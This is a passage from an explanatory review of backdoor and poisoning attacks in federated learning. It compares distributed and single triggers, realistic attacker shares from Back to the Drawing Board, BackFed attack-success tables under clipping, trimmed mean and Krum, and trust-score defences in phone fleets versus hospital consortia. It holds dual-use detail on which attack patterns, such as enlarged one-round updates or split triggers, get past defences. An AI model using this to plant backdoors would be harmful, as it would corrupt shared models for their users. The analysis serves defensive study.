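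This affects how to read earlier results. In the meta-Stackelberg experiments, for example, the distributed backdoor may have been harder to stop than the ordinary one largely because it had 20 attackers instead of 5.

Splitting also changes what the model learns. In a model trained on the pieces, the most effective single piece worked 86% as often as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in a model trained on the whole trigger. A server could therefore block the whole trigger while several pieces still work. None of the 15 papers that Lian and colleagues checked had tested for this when using the distributed attack. In their own tests, a repair based on Neural Cleanse suppressed both the pieces and the whole trigger, but after the repair, attack success was still 23 points higher for a backdoor split across the corners than for an unsplit one.

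Eight of the 15 papers didn't say whether the server sampled the attackers at random or the experiment put them in every round, so a reader can't tell how many poisoned updates the defence had to handle.

### How many attackers are realistic?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which had two Google researchers among its four authors, argues that most papers assume far too many attackers. It distinguishes cross-device systems, which have thousands to billions of phones or similar clients, from cross-silo systems, which have up to about 100 organisations.

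In papers on untargeted attacks, 20% to 50% of clients were typically malicious. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a cheap phone at about $25, so the hardware alone would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker who hijacked other people's phones instead would have to evade malware detection and keep the attack code compatible with a changing app. Anyone able to do that might make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

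The proposed ceilings on compromised clients are 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires control of the device's software. They come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from a count of actual compromises. In a system with a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 devices, or $2.5 million worth at $25 each.

At these levels, untargeted attacks did limited damage even to plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with 0.1% data poisoning and to 82.9% with 0.01% model poisoning. Model poisoning had a larger effect on a dataset of shopping records, reducing accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Its introduction reports accuracy drops of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning, while its results section reports drops of about 5 and 2.

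The CIFAR-10 simulation had only 1,000 clients, so 0.01% of them would be a tenth of a client. The simulation must have represented this share another way, perhaps as the probability that each selected client is malicious.

Shejwalkar and colleagues measure damage using the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, which also favours plain averaging, even though they note that one malicious update can stop plain averaging from learning anything more. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients malicious, an attacker appears about once in 200 rounds, so the highest accuracy may come from a model saved before any attack. A server would benefit from that accuracy only if it noticed the attack and restored that version.

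A low share of attackers does not by itself make plain averaging safe, because larger rounds are more likely to include an attacker. According to the same paper, a production system may select up to 5,000 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, at least one attacker would take part in 39% of rounds of that size, compared with 0.5% of rounds with 50 clients.

The case for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, untargeted attacks at realistic levels reduced accuracy by no more than about one point. When 0.1% of clients mounted model poisoning for 5,000 rounds, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean and fell by less than 5% under norm clipping. Clipping also takes much less computation. With 5,000 updates, Multi-Krum compares about 12.5 million pairs, while clipping measures each update once. Limiting how much data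 each client can contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

Zhang and colleagues object that testing so few attackers leaves the effect of larger groups unclear. An attacker might also register fake clients, as in the tests of PoisonedFL, instead of hijacking real ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators can prevent this, and say that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. Their low ceilings on the share of malicious clients therefore apply only to systems with effective identity checks.

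### Backdoors with few attackers

*Back to the Drawing Board* tests only untargeted attacks, so its results do not cover backdoors. It acknowledges that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, even though the same technique has no effect as an untargeted attack.

In the Reddit experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, eight attackers planted a backdoor by model poisoning. They made up 0.01% of participants, which equals the proposed ceiling for model poisoning. Data poisoning alone required 400 attackers, or 0.5% of participants, which is five times the proposed ceiling for that kind of attack.

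The number of malicious updates that reach the server can matter more than the number of attackers. In one experiment by Lian and colleagues, a single client among 100 sent one enlarged update, and the backdoor's success rate reached at least 90%. After 100 honest rounds, the success rate was 22.8 percentage points higher when four attackers had each sent one such update than when one attacker had sent one. When one attacker had sent four, the success rate was within 6.1 points of the four-attacker result.

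An attacker who rarely takes part has a strong reason to enlarge its update, and this makes it easier to stop. *BackFed* compares one round of enlarged updates with many rounds of normal-sized ones. Attack success on CIFAR-10, in percent, was:

| Defence | One round, enlarged updates | Many rounds, normal-sized updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4 | 58.2 |
| Norm clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 |
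| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 |

Norm clipping stopped the one-round attack but barely weakened the repeated one. It therefore suits a very large population in which each attacker appears once or twice and attackers make up a tiny share of every round. The repeated attack is the greater danger in a small federation where the same clients keep returning.

### What the server learns about a client it rarely sees

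A defence based on beliefs or trust scores needs repeated observations of the same client. In the earlier example, the server needed about 23 signals to raise its belief about a constant attacker from 0.2 to 0.95. The number of rounds this takes depends on how often clients return:

| System | Clients | Clients per round | Average rounds between appearances | Rounds for 23 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
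| Ten hospitals | 10 | 10 | 1 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 in *BackFed* | 100 | 10 | 10 | 230 |
| FEMNIST in *BackFed* | 3,550 | 30 | 118 | 2,700 |
| Sentiment140 in *BackFed* | 660,120 | 50 | 13,200 | 304,000 |
| A billion phones | 1,000,000,000 | 5,000 | 200,000 | 4,600,000 |

Sentiment140 is a dataset for classifying short texts as positive or negative. The last row combines the keyboard's number of installations with the largest round size Shejwalkar and colleagues mention, on the assumption that every phone is eligible.

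Suppose a server samples each client in one round out of a thousand on average, and training lasts 500 rounds. The server has a 61% chance of never seeing a given client, a 30% chance of seeing it once, and a 9% chance of seeing it more than once. One signal would leave the server's belief that the client is malicious at either 0.33 or 0.13, and neither would justify excluding the client permanently. Even after 10,000 rounds, the server would have only about ten signals per client, and its belief that a constant attacker is malicious would typically be around 0.63.

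The starting belief of 0.2 is also far too high for a large system if the proposed ceilings are right. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the odds that a given client is malicious start at 1 to 9,999. Each suspicious signal doubles those odds, so it would take 14 in a row to raise the server's belief above 0.5. With the usual mixture of signals, reaching a belief of 0.95 would take about 63 appearances, or 63,000 rounds.

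Rare attackers also make false alarms a much bigger problem. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a filter that catches every attacker but wrongly flags 5% of honest clients would flag about 500 honest clients for each attacker.

Secure aggregation would remove even these few signals. *BackFed* assumes that the server can read every update, and many of the defences in the other benchmark also need this access. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the applications in use in 2021, including those of Google, Apple and WeBank, all combined updates by plain averaging, which works with secure aggregation. To clip updates reliably as well, an operator would need proofs such as those in *RoFL*.

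### A consortium of ten hospitals

The server gets much more evidence when ten hospitals take part in every round. Over 500 rounds, it gets 500 signals about each hospital, and its belief that a constant attacker is malicious would typically reach 0.95 within about 23 rounds. Multi-Krum also needs little computation, since it compares only 45 pairs of updates per round.

Percentages such as 0.01% don't apply here, because one malicious hospital is already 10% of the clients. The argument that attacks are unlikely has to depend on what the institutions are like. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that hospitals and banks have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. A hospital that manipulated its updates would risk breaching its contract, and an outside hacker would need lasting control of its systems, which is harder than stealing data once. For these reasons,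 they consider model poisoning impractical in such a consortium and didn't test it there.

They did test false data from the organisations' own customers or patients in a simulation with 50 organisations, and it had no effect on accuracy even with plain averaging. Honest users outweighed the malicious ones within each organisation when the malicious users were spread out, and the other organisations outweighed them when they were concentrated in a few. These attacks were untargeted, so the result doesn't cover backdoors. A consortium of ten organisations also has fewer honest members to dilute one bad dataset.

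More evidence can also lead the server to classify an honest hospital as malicious with high confidence. Suppose one hospital treats unusual patients and its updates look suspicious in half the rounds, while the server assumes a rate of 30% for honest clients. The log-odds that the hospital is malicious would rise by about 0.07 per round, and the server's estimated probability would typically reach 0.95 after about 65 rounds. A phone with equally unusual data, sampled once in a thousand rounds, would take about 65,000 rounds to reach the same probability. Excluding the hospital would remove a tenth of the clients and perhaps every case of a rare disease. With only ten members, however, the consortium can ask a suspected hospital to check its data and software before the server excludes it.
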